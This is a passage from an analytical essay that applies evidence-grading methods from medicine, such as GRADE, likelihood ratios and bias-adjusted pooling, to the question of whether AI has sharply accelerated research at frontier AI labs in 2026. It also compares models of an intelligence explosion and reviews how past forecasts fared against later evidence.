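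A comparison between the research teams would be the most useful source, because it would probably understate AI's effect. Together with an index that overstates the effect, it would provide the lower and upper bounds that are missing for autumn 2026. However, a company would have to run the experiment and publish the result.

### Weaknesses and replies

Triangulation depends on knowing the direction of each bias, which can be uncertain. METR thought its follow-up trial probably gave a lower bound because of the missing people and tasks. But developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time, which could have biased the result either way. The bias in self-reports may also be changing. People who know about the 2025 trial may now give more cautious answers, and if enough of them overcorrect, self-reports that used to be too high will become too low. The true value could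 then lie outside the range that forecasters believe contains it.

Lawlor and colleagues acknowledge that one approach can have several biases in different directions, some of which become apparent only during the analysis. Gutierrez and colleagues recommend estimating the size of each bias from data wherever possible, because many that look serious in theory turn out to be minor. METR began to do this by asking developers whether they were withholding tasks, but their answers were not enough to calculate the effect. Until someone measures these biases, forecasters should date each judgement about a bias's direction and review it when the tools change.

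A more basic criticism is that the sources may not measure the same thing. Treur and colleagues report that critics in the social sciences have raised this about studies that combine interviews with statistics, because two very different methods may capture different aspects of reality. Time horizons, lines of code and points on a capability index differ from one another at least as much as interviews and statistics do.

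Defenders reply that researchers can often convert one quantity into another. Cholesterol trials last only about five years, and Gutierrez and colleagues note that they show roughly 40% of the effect found in genetic studies, which reflect lifelong exposure. Because this ratio is fairly stable, researchers can in principle combine the two. Conversions between AI measures are much less reliable. For example, converting labour uplift into the pace of progress requires a labour exponent that nobody has established, so two sources can appear to agree or disagree because of the exponent someone chose. Forecasters should compare sources that measure the same quantity whenever they can, and treat converted figures as rough estimates.

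Triangulation is also better at establishing the direction of an effect than its size. Lawlor and colleagues stress that results can point to the same conclusion without being close enough to pool, and they expect triangulation to remain mostly qualitative for now. Gutierrez and colleagues respond that direction is often enough, because many decisions depend only on whether something is helpful or harmful. Direction alone is less likely to be enough for an early warning. AI could speed up research by 10% or by 200%, and only the larger speedup would leave governments with far less time than they expected.

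Disagreement between sources can be useful even when it leaves the size of the effect open. Wolters argues that it should prompt researchers to specify what evidence would resolve it, not just call for more research. For AI, the most valuable addition would be a recent estimate that probably errs on the low side, from inside a leading company. Another staff survey or count of merged code would add much less, even with a very large sample. Wolters also suggests using investigators who are more or less independent of each other, since people who run every part of a project may report only the results that agree. METR ran both trials, the survey of technical workers, and the assessment of Anthropic, so other teams should repeat at least some of that work.

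## Grading the certainty of each body of evidence

Triangulation compares the directions of different biases, but it does not rate how far to trust each source. Medical reviewers most often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for this. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011), the first in a long series of papers by the system's developers, suggests tables that show the size of each effect next to the certainty of the evidence for it. Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues acknowledge in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) that the guidance had become partly out of date and poorly organised, so they published a shorter version, Core GRADE.

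### Four levels and two starting points

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* summarises GRADE's four levels of certainty. The last column of the table adapts standard wording from *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* (Smedslund, Østerås and Hestevik, 2025), a review of technology that tracks patients' health at home.

| Certainty | Meaning | How to word a finding |
|---|---|---|
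| High | Raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate | AI speeds up progress |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different | AI probably speeds up progress |
| Low | Confidence is limited, and the true effect may be substantially different | AI may speed up progress |
| Very low | Raters have very little confidence, and the true effect is likely to be substantially different | It is uncertain whether AI speeds up progress |

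Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment fails to remove. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies, start this evidence at high too, then lower it for confounding. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expects both routes to end at the same rating, since starting at low makes the usual deduction in advance.

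Evidence that starts with a high rating can still end with a lower one. All 40 studies in the review by Smedslund and colleagues were randomised trials, but the certainty of their results ranged from moderate to very low.

### Reasons to lower or raise a rating

Five kinds of problem can each lower a rating by one level, or sometimes two. One is risk of bias, which covers flaws in how researchers designed or ran a study, such as missing results or participants who know which treatment they are getting. A flaw does not always lower the rating. Guyatt and colleagues describe malaria trials in which doctors knew which patients were taking an extra drug, primaquine. That knowledge should have led the doctors to blame more symptoms on the drug, but the trials found no increase in side effects. The bias could not explain that result, so the reviewers did not lower the rating.

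Inconsistency means that studies disagree by more than chance or known differences between them can explain. Imprecision means that the confidence interval is too wide, usually because it includes values on both sides of the threshold for a decision. Publication bias arises when researchers or companies hold back unwelcome results. For example, US regulators judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive.

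*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the evidence and the question in population, intervention, comparison or outcome. The same study can be direct evidence for one question and indirect for another. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden, inviting people for a colonoscopy lowered their risk of bowel cancer by 18%, although many of those invited never had one. For Norwegians who did, the estimated reduction was 45%. The 18% is direct evidence for a health minister planning a screening programme, but indirect evidence for a patient who has already decided to attend.

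Anthropic's trial with social scientists has the same limitation. It measured the effect of offering people a coding agent, which is weak evidence about a company where nearly everyone uses one.

Raters can also raise the certainty of non-randomised evidence. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists three reasons:

- The effect is large. Under Core GRADE, a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 by two, because confounding strong enough to explain such effects is rare.
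- The effect grows with the dose.
- The remaining biases would all have made the effect look smaller, and it appeared anyway.

Core GRADE uses only the first two. One example of a large effect is that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high among babies who slept on their fronts as among those who slept on their backs.

### One question for all the evidence

GRADE users fix the question before they rate anything, and Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, explains how to break it into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. The question here is whether AI is now raising the pace of capability progress at a frontier lab well above its earlier rate. In GRADE's terms it has these parts:

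- **Population:** research staff at a leading AI company in autumn 2026
- **Intervention:** the AI systems they now work with
- **Comparison:** the same staff and computing power, but with the AI systems of the period before October 2025
- **Outcome:** the rate of capability progress

"Well above" needs a number, and a reasonable choice is 1.5 times the pace the company would otherwise have had, because a capability three years away would then arrive in two.

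### Rating the evidence on AI research

The ratings in the table apply GRADE's rules informally, without the trained panel and systematic search of a medical review. Each number is how many levels of certainty that body of evidence loses.

| Evidence | Start | Risk of bias | Inconsistency | Indirectness | Imprecision | Publication bias | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | High | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Very low |
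| Self-reports | Low | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Very low |
| Adoption and code output | Low | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | Very low |
| Company-level measures | Low | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Very low |

Very low is the lowest possible rating, so some of these deductions don't change the result. They still show which weaknesses better evidence would have to avoid.

**Randomised trials.** Taken at face value, METR's two trials suggest that the answer is no. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress and the labour exponent is 0.5, a pace 1.5 times as fast requires a labour uplift of about 3. The highest value in any of METR's confidence intervals is 1.61, so imprecision does not lower the trials' grade, although their samples were small. Newer tools and different kinds of work probably explain why the trials' results range from a slowdown to the twofold speed-up in reproducing published papers. METR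 published even unwelcome or unreliable results, so there is no sign of publication bias.

The trials lose one level for risk of bias. In METR's follow-up, some developers did not finish tasks they had to do without AI, which probably hid part of AI's benefit. The follow-up found little benefit, and this flaw might be the reason. If it had found a large benefit despite the flaw, raters could have ignored the flaw, as in the malaria trials.

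Indirectness lowers the trials' rating by two more levels. Its effect is easier to see in METR's first trial, which was much less affected by unfinished tasks. That trial deserves a high or moderate rating on its own question, whether the AI tools of early 2025 sped up experienced open-source developers. Indirectness alone lowers its rating to low or very low on the question about a frontier lab. The developers were not AI researchers at a leading company, their tools are long out of date, and METR measured the time per task instead of the pace of AI progress. Recruiting more developers of the same kind would not have fixed any of these problems.

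**Self-reports.** Surveys have no comparison group except the one that respondents imagine. Guyatt and colleagues almost always lower the certainty rating of studies without a comparison group from low to very low. Self-reports lose another level for indirectness because they concern people's own productivity. Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview also asked staff to compare themselves with people who had no AI. Guyatt and colleagues describe a similar problem in trials of new antipsychotic drugs, where manufacturers compared their products with excessive doses of an older drug, which made the new drugs look better tolerated than they were.

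The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is far above GRADE's threshold for a very large effect, but it should not raise the rating. The threshold is based on how strong confounding can plausibly be in a well-conducted study, so it does not account for errors staff may make in imagining how their work would have gone without AI.

Reported uplift has risen with each stronger model, but this apparent dose-response relationship doesn't make the evidence more certain. Several studies once found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee. As Anthropic's models improved, its staff probably also came to expect more of AI and gained experience with it, and either change could raise the uplift they report.

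Figures on **adoption and code output** compare a company with its own past, when many other things were different, so they lose a level for risk of bias. They lose two for indirectness because lines of code are a surrogate, something researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters. In an example from Guyatt and colleagues, evidence that a drug improves calcium and phosphate in patients with kidney failure loses two levels as evidence that the drug prevents fractures. Evidence on bone density, which is more closely linked to fractures, may lose only one. Lines of code are more like calcium, since an eightfold rise could accompany only a modest acceleration in research. The figures also lose a level for publication bias, because they come mostly from companies that choose what to release, and some of those companies sell coding agents.

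**Company-level measures.** METR's assessment of Anthropic covers the right company, period and outcome, so it loses no certainty for indirectness. It loses one level for risk of bias because hiring, research compute and new training methods could explain part of the acceleration. It loses another for inconsistency because Google DeepMind reported steady progress and nobody has established why the two companies differ.

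The deduction for imprecision follows from METR's figures. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, progress without AI's added help would have been 1.2 times the old pace, so AI has made it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR would also not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The same calculation then gives about 1.2 or 2.1, which are on either side of 1.5.

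Although all four ratings are very low, evidence from a better study could be rated much higher. If a company randomly chose which research teams got a new model first, the evidence would start at high certainty and lose one level because a team's output is only a surrogate for the company's progress. Because teams share tools, the comparison would probably understate the model's effect. If the company still found a large effect, raters would not have to lower the rating again for this bias, and the evidence could end at moderate certainty.

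### Why benchmarks do not fit

The table leaves out benchmarks because they do not compare groups of people. GRADE rates the certainty that an intervention changes an outcome, while a time horizon describes what a model can do alone. A benchmark can measure that ability very accurately without measuring an effect on anyone's research. Such evidence has no obvious starting level in GRADE. Treating benchmarks as surrogates and lowering them by two levels would make the rating look more rigorous than it is.

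They are still useful for judging indirectness. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials found that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then emerged, with changes to the part of the virus that the antibodies attach to. Nobody had tested the treatments in patients with the new variant, but laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. According to Guyatt and colleagues, the guideline panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the treatments.

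Benchmarks can serve the same purpose as those laboratory tests. They show that the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in METR's 2025 trial, which is a good reason not to apply the slowdown found in that trial to current tools. However, benchmarks do not measure how much current tools change developers' speed.

### Where careful raters could differ

Developers withheld some tasks from METR's follow-up, and two careful raters could disagree about how to classify this flaw. The developers withheld the tasks before METR randomly assigned any, so the comparison between the remaining tasks is fair, but those tasks are less typical of the developers' work. This is a problem of indirectness, though a rater could reasonably call it bias. Counting it under both headings would lower the rating twice for one flaw, a mistake that Guyatt and colleagues warn some assessment tools encourage.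 A rater who counted it once and considered the trial's other flaws minor would rate the trials as low instead of very low.

The rating of company-level measures also depends on judgement. Someone who asked only about Anthropic would have no reason to lower it for Google DeepMind's different result. If the threshold were 1.2 instead of 1.5, even the lowest estimate of AI's effect, 1.23 before rounding, would be just above it, and there would be no deduction for imprecision. A rater who had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted might also be satisfied that AI caused most of the acceleration. Together, these changes would leave the rating at low. It would be unlikely to reach moderate, because none of GRADE's reasons to raise a rating would clearly apply.

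Published studies of GRADE have found very different levels of agreement between raters. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two students was 0.31 when they relied on their overall impression and 0.66 when they used GRADE. For members of the working group, the figures were 0.27 and 0.72.

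In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) found much less agreement than Mustafa and colleagues did when experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three of their own reviews. For the overall rating, kappa (0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict, 1 when they always agree) was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. They could not calculate kappa for the third, but the raters agreed 58% of the time. Training may partly explain the difference, since Mustafa and colleagues' participants completed two exercises first and many had helped to develop GRADE.

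Agreement on indirectness matters most for AI because indirectness accounts for the largest deductions. Hartling and colleagues' raters always agreed about indirectness in two reviews but only 41% of the time in the third. They also used a narrow definition that left out differences in population. Raters of AI evidence would probably agree less often, because they would have to consider differences in people, tools and outcomes together.

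### Certainty is not probability

GRADE rates how good the evidence is. It does not give the probability that AI has sped up research, which is what a forecaster wants to know, so reading "very low certainty" as "very low risk" would be a serious mistake in an early-warning system. If a forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that AI had raised the pace of research by at least half, and then received evidence too weak to change that view, the estimate would still be about 40%.

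Two findings with the same certainty rating can turn out very differently. In the 1990s, low-quality evidence suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts after menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it raised their risk of breast cancer. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) report in *GRADE guidelines* that the protection later proved false, at least for women well past menopause, while the cancer risk proved real. Doctors had enthusiastically encouraged their patients to take the hormones, although the evidence justified only a weak recommendation.

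Researchers tested a version of GRADE used by evidence-review centres in the United States and found that its ratings were only slightly better than chance at predicting which estimates would stay stable as new studies appeared.

Ratings of AI evidence also need updating more often than most medical ratings. Smedslund and colleagues excluded monitoring programmes from before 2013 because the technology had changed, but they could still use trials of technology up to about ten years old. METR published the results of its follow-up in February 2026, and by April Anthropic's staff were using a much stronger model. People who write guidelines on diabetes devices have a milder version of this problem, and they either exclude studies of obsolete devices or include them with a lower rating. For AI, excluding everything obsolete would leave almost no trials with a control group working without AI,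 so raters have to accept the indirectness and date each rating.

Even so, GRADE is useful for evidence about AI because it requires raters to give a reason each time they lower a certainty rating. Someone who trusts METR's trials more than its assessment of Anthropic can then say whether the disagreement is about bias, indirectness or the threshold.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE keeps the certainty of evidence separate from the strength of a recommendation. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, all or almost all people would follow a strong recommendation, while informed people could reasonably choose differently when a recommendation is weak. Panels consider the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what people value and what the intervention costs. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) generally reserves strong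 recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty but allows exceptions. Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which low or very low certainty can be enough for a strong recommendation.

| What the evidence shows | What a panel can strongly recommend | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Low certainty of benefit when life is in danger | Using the treatment | Vitamin K for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who has a brain haemorrhage |
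| Low certainty of benefit, high certainty of harm or great expense | Avoiding the intervention | Whole-body scans to look for cancer |
| Low certainty that two options work equally well, high certainty that one does less harm | Choosing the less harmful one | Drugs instead of radiation or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma |
| High certainty that two options work equally well, low certainty that one is harmful | Choosing the other one | Avoiding certain blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy |
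| High certainty of modest benefit, low certainty of catastrophic harm | Avoiding the intervention | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In each case, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Deciding how to treat avian flu closely resembles judging an emerging technology. The evidence for the antiviral drug oseltamivir was of very low quality. It came from a few patients, early laboratory and animal research, and studies of seasonal flu. The panel still strongly recommended the drug, partly because the disease was severe. It also noted that treating occasional cases did not cost much.

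By the same reasoning, weak evidence of an acceleration could justify a strong recommendation for a low-burden precaution, such as having AI companies report their internal capability scores to governments in confidence. Stopping useful research would be much harder to justify, because a mistake would do more harm. The exception in the testosterone case may not justify stopping it either. AI research could also lead to a catastrophe, but the exception is for modest benefits, and the benefits of faster research could be large. Even a low-burden precaution needs some reason to think it would work, and evidence that AI has sped up research does not show which response would reduce the danger.

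## Combining the sources into a probability

To get a probability from evidence of low certainty, a forecaster has to judge how much more expected each observation is if AI research is accelerating sharply than if it is not. This is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if there is a sharp acceleration) / P(observation if there is not)

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities, then gives

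new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Even impressive evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1 if people expected it whether or not an acceleration was coming. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (generalists with an excellent forecasting record) how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that AI beating humans on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench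 would not be very informative, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

They also estimated the probability they would give if AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the specialists' rose only to 20.5%. These medians imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and 1.03 for the specialists, who may have thought such success likely anyway. The ratios are rough because the participants were few and some seem to have understood the questions differently.

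A likelihood ratio also cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance of seeing the observation if the hypothesis is false. As nostalgebraist points out, nobody credited coding agents when OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. If a forecaster guesses that a company has a 30% chance of such a doubling without much help from AI, Anthropic's later doubling alone can have a ratio of at most about 3.3 as evidence that AI caused it.

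### Sources that make the same errors

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the sources' errors are independent. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and sees four signals of acceleration, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The odds rise from 1:9 to 81:9, a probability of 90%.

If every pair of signals has errors with a correlation of *r*, then *n* signals count as only

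*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the four signals count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6. The combined ratio is 3^1.6, or about 5.8, and the probability is only 39%.

| Correlation between errors | Independent signals the four are worth | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 81 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 15.6 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 39% |
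| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The calculation is exact when the signals follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, an acceleration shifts them all by the same amount, and their errors have the same correlation whether or not there is an acceleration. For other signals it is an approximation. The relevant correlation is between the errors, not the signals, because accurate sources agree simply by being right.

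The same problem affects averages. Suppose each of *n* estimates has an error variance of *s*², and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Each error can be split into a part that all the sources share and a part specific to its source. As *n* grows, the source-specific parts tend to cancel, so (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but the shared part stays in the average. With *r* at 0.5, averaging four estimates cuts the variance to 62.5% of a single estimate's, and averaging a hundred cuts it only to 50.5%.

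In the invented example, an unlimited number of such signals would count as only two independent ones, and the probability would never exceed 50%. Adding a fifth signal of the same kind would raise the probability from 39% to 41%, while adding one with a ratio of 3 and errors unrelated to those of the first four would raise it to 66%.

Nobody has measured these correlations for evidence about AI research, so a forecaster has to guess them from what the sources have in common, such as the overlap between staff surveys and code counts. Raising the assumed correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the probability from 63% to 29% for the same four signals.

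### Adjusting for bias before pooling

The variance formula covers uncertainty about a shared error, but forecasters often also know the error's probable direction. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes a method for using this knowledge. It shifts each estimate to correct for its expected bias, increases the estimate's variance to allow for uncertainty about that bias, and then pools the estimates.

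Turner and colleagues tested the method on anti-D, a preventive treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood that protects babies in later pregnancies. Only one of the eight comparative studies was randomised, and many compared treated women with earlier patients. The official British appraisal had based its main conclusions on the two studies it considered most relevant. Turner and colleagues used all eight but gave less weight to the weaker ones.

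The method started with an idealised version of each study that had the same aims and no flaws. Differences between the real study and the idealised one are internal biases, and differences between the idealised study and the question of interest are external biases. Experts used checklists to find possible biases, then marked on a scale how large each might be. The adjustment moved the pooled estimate about 10% further from no effect and almost tripled its variance, which made the interval about 1.7 times as wide.

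This procedure would help raters classify the tasks that developers withheld from METR's follow-up trial, which could otherwise count as either bias or indirectness. If the idealised trial covers all of the developers' ordinary work, the missing tasks are an internal bias. The difference between open-source developers and the staff of an AI company is an external bias. Writing down the idealised trial makes it harder to count one flaw twice.

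In simplified form, the pooled estimate is

Σ *w* × (*y* − *b*) / Σ *w*, with *w* = 1 / (*s*² + *u*²)

Here *y* is a study's estimate, *b* its expected bias, *s*² its sampling variance and *u*² the variance expressing uncertainty about the bias. Turner and colleagues add another variance for unexplained differences between studies. The table applies the simplified formula to an invented survey and an invented trial of the same group of workers. It uses logarithms so that a bias multiplies an uplift instead of adding to it.

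| | Survey | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reported speed uplift | 3 | 1.2 |
| Expected bias | 1.6 times too high | 1.25 times too low |
| Uplift after the shift | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Sampling error (standard deviation of the logarithm) | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty about the bias (same scale) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight in the pooled estimate | 27% | 73% |

The pooled uplift is 1.6, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 2.4. Pooling the raw figures by sampling error alone would have given 2.3, with an interval from 1.9 to 2.7. This interval is narrower, but it contains neither the survey's result nor the trial's. Surveying far more people would not help much, because nearly all of the survey's uncertainty is about its bias. Even with no sampling error, the survey's weight would rise only to 28%.

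The method needs good estimates of the biases, and medicine has more evidence for these than AI research does. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine expert assessments of each trial with measurements of bias from a large collection of earlier meta-analyses. In *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*, they examined whether the two approaches agree. For self-reports about AI, forecasters have only one trial, from 2025, and they can't tell from it whether to subtract the error or divide by it.

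The simple formula also treats the errors of different sources as independent. A forecaster who pooled a staff survey with an estimate from code output would have to account for the correlation between their errors, or the interval would again be too narrow.

### Keeping two hypotheses apart

Pooling assumes that the sources all estimate the same quantity. When they conflict strongly, the average can be a value that nobody has reason to believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company is equally likely to be progressing at its old pace or twice as fast. A capability that would take 36 months at the old pace would take 18 at the doubled pace. At the average pace, 1.5 times the old one, it would take 24 months, but a plan based on that date would be six months late if the pace has doubled.

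It is better to keep both hypotheses and update the odds between them with each new observation. This also suits ambiguous evidence, such as much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, in which compute for experiments is about as important as AI's help. If that compute had grown to twice its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's model, even if AI's help had not changed. The two explanations differ in how much researchers should be willing to give up to keep their AI. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its frontier models.

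OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, and by Tadepalli's account the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a labour uplift of about 1.3 and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Such an answer would be surprising if AI were making these researchers seven times faster, especially because self-reports usually overstate the speedup. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose staff use different models. The comparison also leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

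One report can also affect several hypotheses by different amounts. Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep speeding up until it produces superintelligence. METR's assessment made him much more confident of the first and moderately more confident of the second. He breaks the second into a three-step loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models.

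Davidson raised his estimate of the first step most. He made only a small change to the second, because a lack of compute could still hold back research later, and a small change to the third. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of the third step more, since progress still became faster and something has to explain it. A single probability of "acceleration" would hide these differences. Tadepalli also claims that AI able to do AI research will soon match experts in other fields. METR's report does not bear on that claim, so its likelihood ratio for the claim is close to 1.

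### How both camps explain away contrary data

A likelihood ratio requires a prediction from each hypothesis, but people who disagree about automation often avoid making predictions. At the CSET workshop, Toner and colleagues found that participants kept talking past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four of these models.

| Model | AI's share of the work | What people still do | Pace of progress |
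|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises towards all of it | Less and less, because faster progress soon overcomes each bottleneck | Keeps speeding up |
| Fizzle | Rises | Less and less | Levels off early, because the research yields too little to drive further gains |
| Amdahl's law | Rises in some areas only | The same hard tasks, such as devising whole research programmes | Manageable, limited by those tasks |
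| Expanding pie | Rises on existing tasks | New kinds of work that AI cannot do yet | Possibly very fast |

In the explosion model, AI might first raise productivity by 20%, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Someone who expects slow progress could object that AI still struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, which suggests limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress could reply that the software connecting the model to the computer is poor, and that performance will catch up once that software improves.

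Evidence of progress can also be read both ways. The fast camp sees the growing share of tasks that AI can do as a sign that the rest will follow. The slow camp can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. If no serious bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or it may not have begun to matter yet.

People can still explain away a result under Bayes' rule, but a forecast that allows for either outcome gains less support when one of them happens. Suppose the fast camp gives a 90% chance that AI will use a computer as well as an office worker within a year, and the slow camp gives 50%. Success would favour the fast camp by 1.8 to 1, and failure would favour the slow camp by 5 to 1. The slow camp can explain either result, but it gains little from one the fast camp also expected. Both camps have to state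 their probabilities beforehand so that neither can adjust them to fit a later explanation.

Where people work may also affect which view they start from. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff of frontier companies. Company staff see more of the evidence, but colleagues see much of the same evidence, so agreement among ten of them counts for less than agreement among ten independent observers.

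### Observations that would separate the models

The most striking figures don't always distinguish between these models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. This work grew from 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 to 26% in August. The increase is strong evidence of automation, but all four models allow AI's share to rise, so it does little to distinguish between them until AI reaches the tasks that the Amdahl's law model reserves for people.

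A list of what researchers still do themselves, updated every few months, would be more useful. The list should keep shrinking under the explosion and fizzle models, and stay much the same under Amdahl's law. If new items replace old ones, that supports the expanding-pie model. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. Both numbers should stay low if AI can carry out research but cannot direct it.

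The explosion and fizzle models differ most in the returns to research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss these returns, written *r*, which describe whether the AI workforce grows fast enough after full automation to make up for discoveries getting harder. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and speeds up if it is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

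These estimates only slightly favour explosion over fizzle, because they rely on limited historical data and simple models. To improve them, analysts would need to know how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

Another test is how well small experiments predict what works at full scale. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The fast camp should therefore expect small experiments to stay reliable, and the slow camp should expect them to become less reliable as models grow. Companies could measure this by recording their predictions before each large training run and counting how many come true.

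Training time could also distinguish the explosion model from the alternatives, since a large run can take three months or more. Under the explosion model, companies should find ways around this delay, for example by repeatedly improving an existing AI model between runs. If big gains keep arriving only with new large runs, that would count against the explosion model. Such evidence accumulates slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic improvement has made an AI model better.

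### What forecasters expected

Forecasters' past results may also help show whose probabilities deserve weight. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That spring, in *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This fits his forecast because, by his formula, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast even if all research labour had sped up by 1.6.

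The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario AI 2027, was also surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment to calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model did, largely because it assumed smaller early speed-ups.

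| Forecast | Later evidence | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 1.7 on METR's central figures, about 1.2 at the low end | Probably too low |
| AI Futures Project: under 4% chance of 1.7 or more by November 2026 | The same | Probably too low |
| Greenblatt: time horizons on easily checked software tasks are 4 times METR's | About 20 times, by his own estimate | Too low |
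| Greenblatt: progress of software agents in 2025 | Somewhat less than he expected | Too high |
| AI 2027: length of task AI completes at 80% success | 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's | Too high, if the figures are comparable |
| METR's 2025 panel: 20% and 8% for a threefold acceleration before 2029 | Still open | Unknown |

The two errors on software tasks come from Greenblatt's own reviews of his forecasts. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that progress on METR's time horizons had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, possibly because of a single jump, but he had expected somewhat faster progress. By spring 2026 he was expecting too little progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI doing software projects that would take people months,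 and he roughly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to just under 30%.

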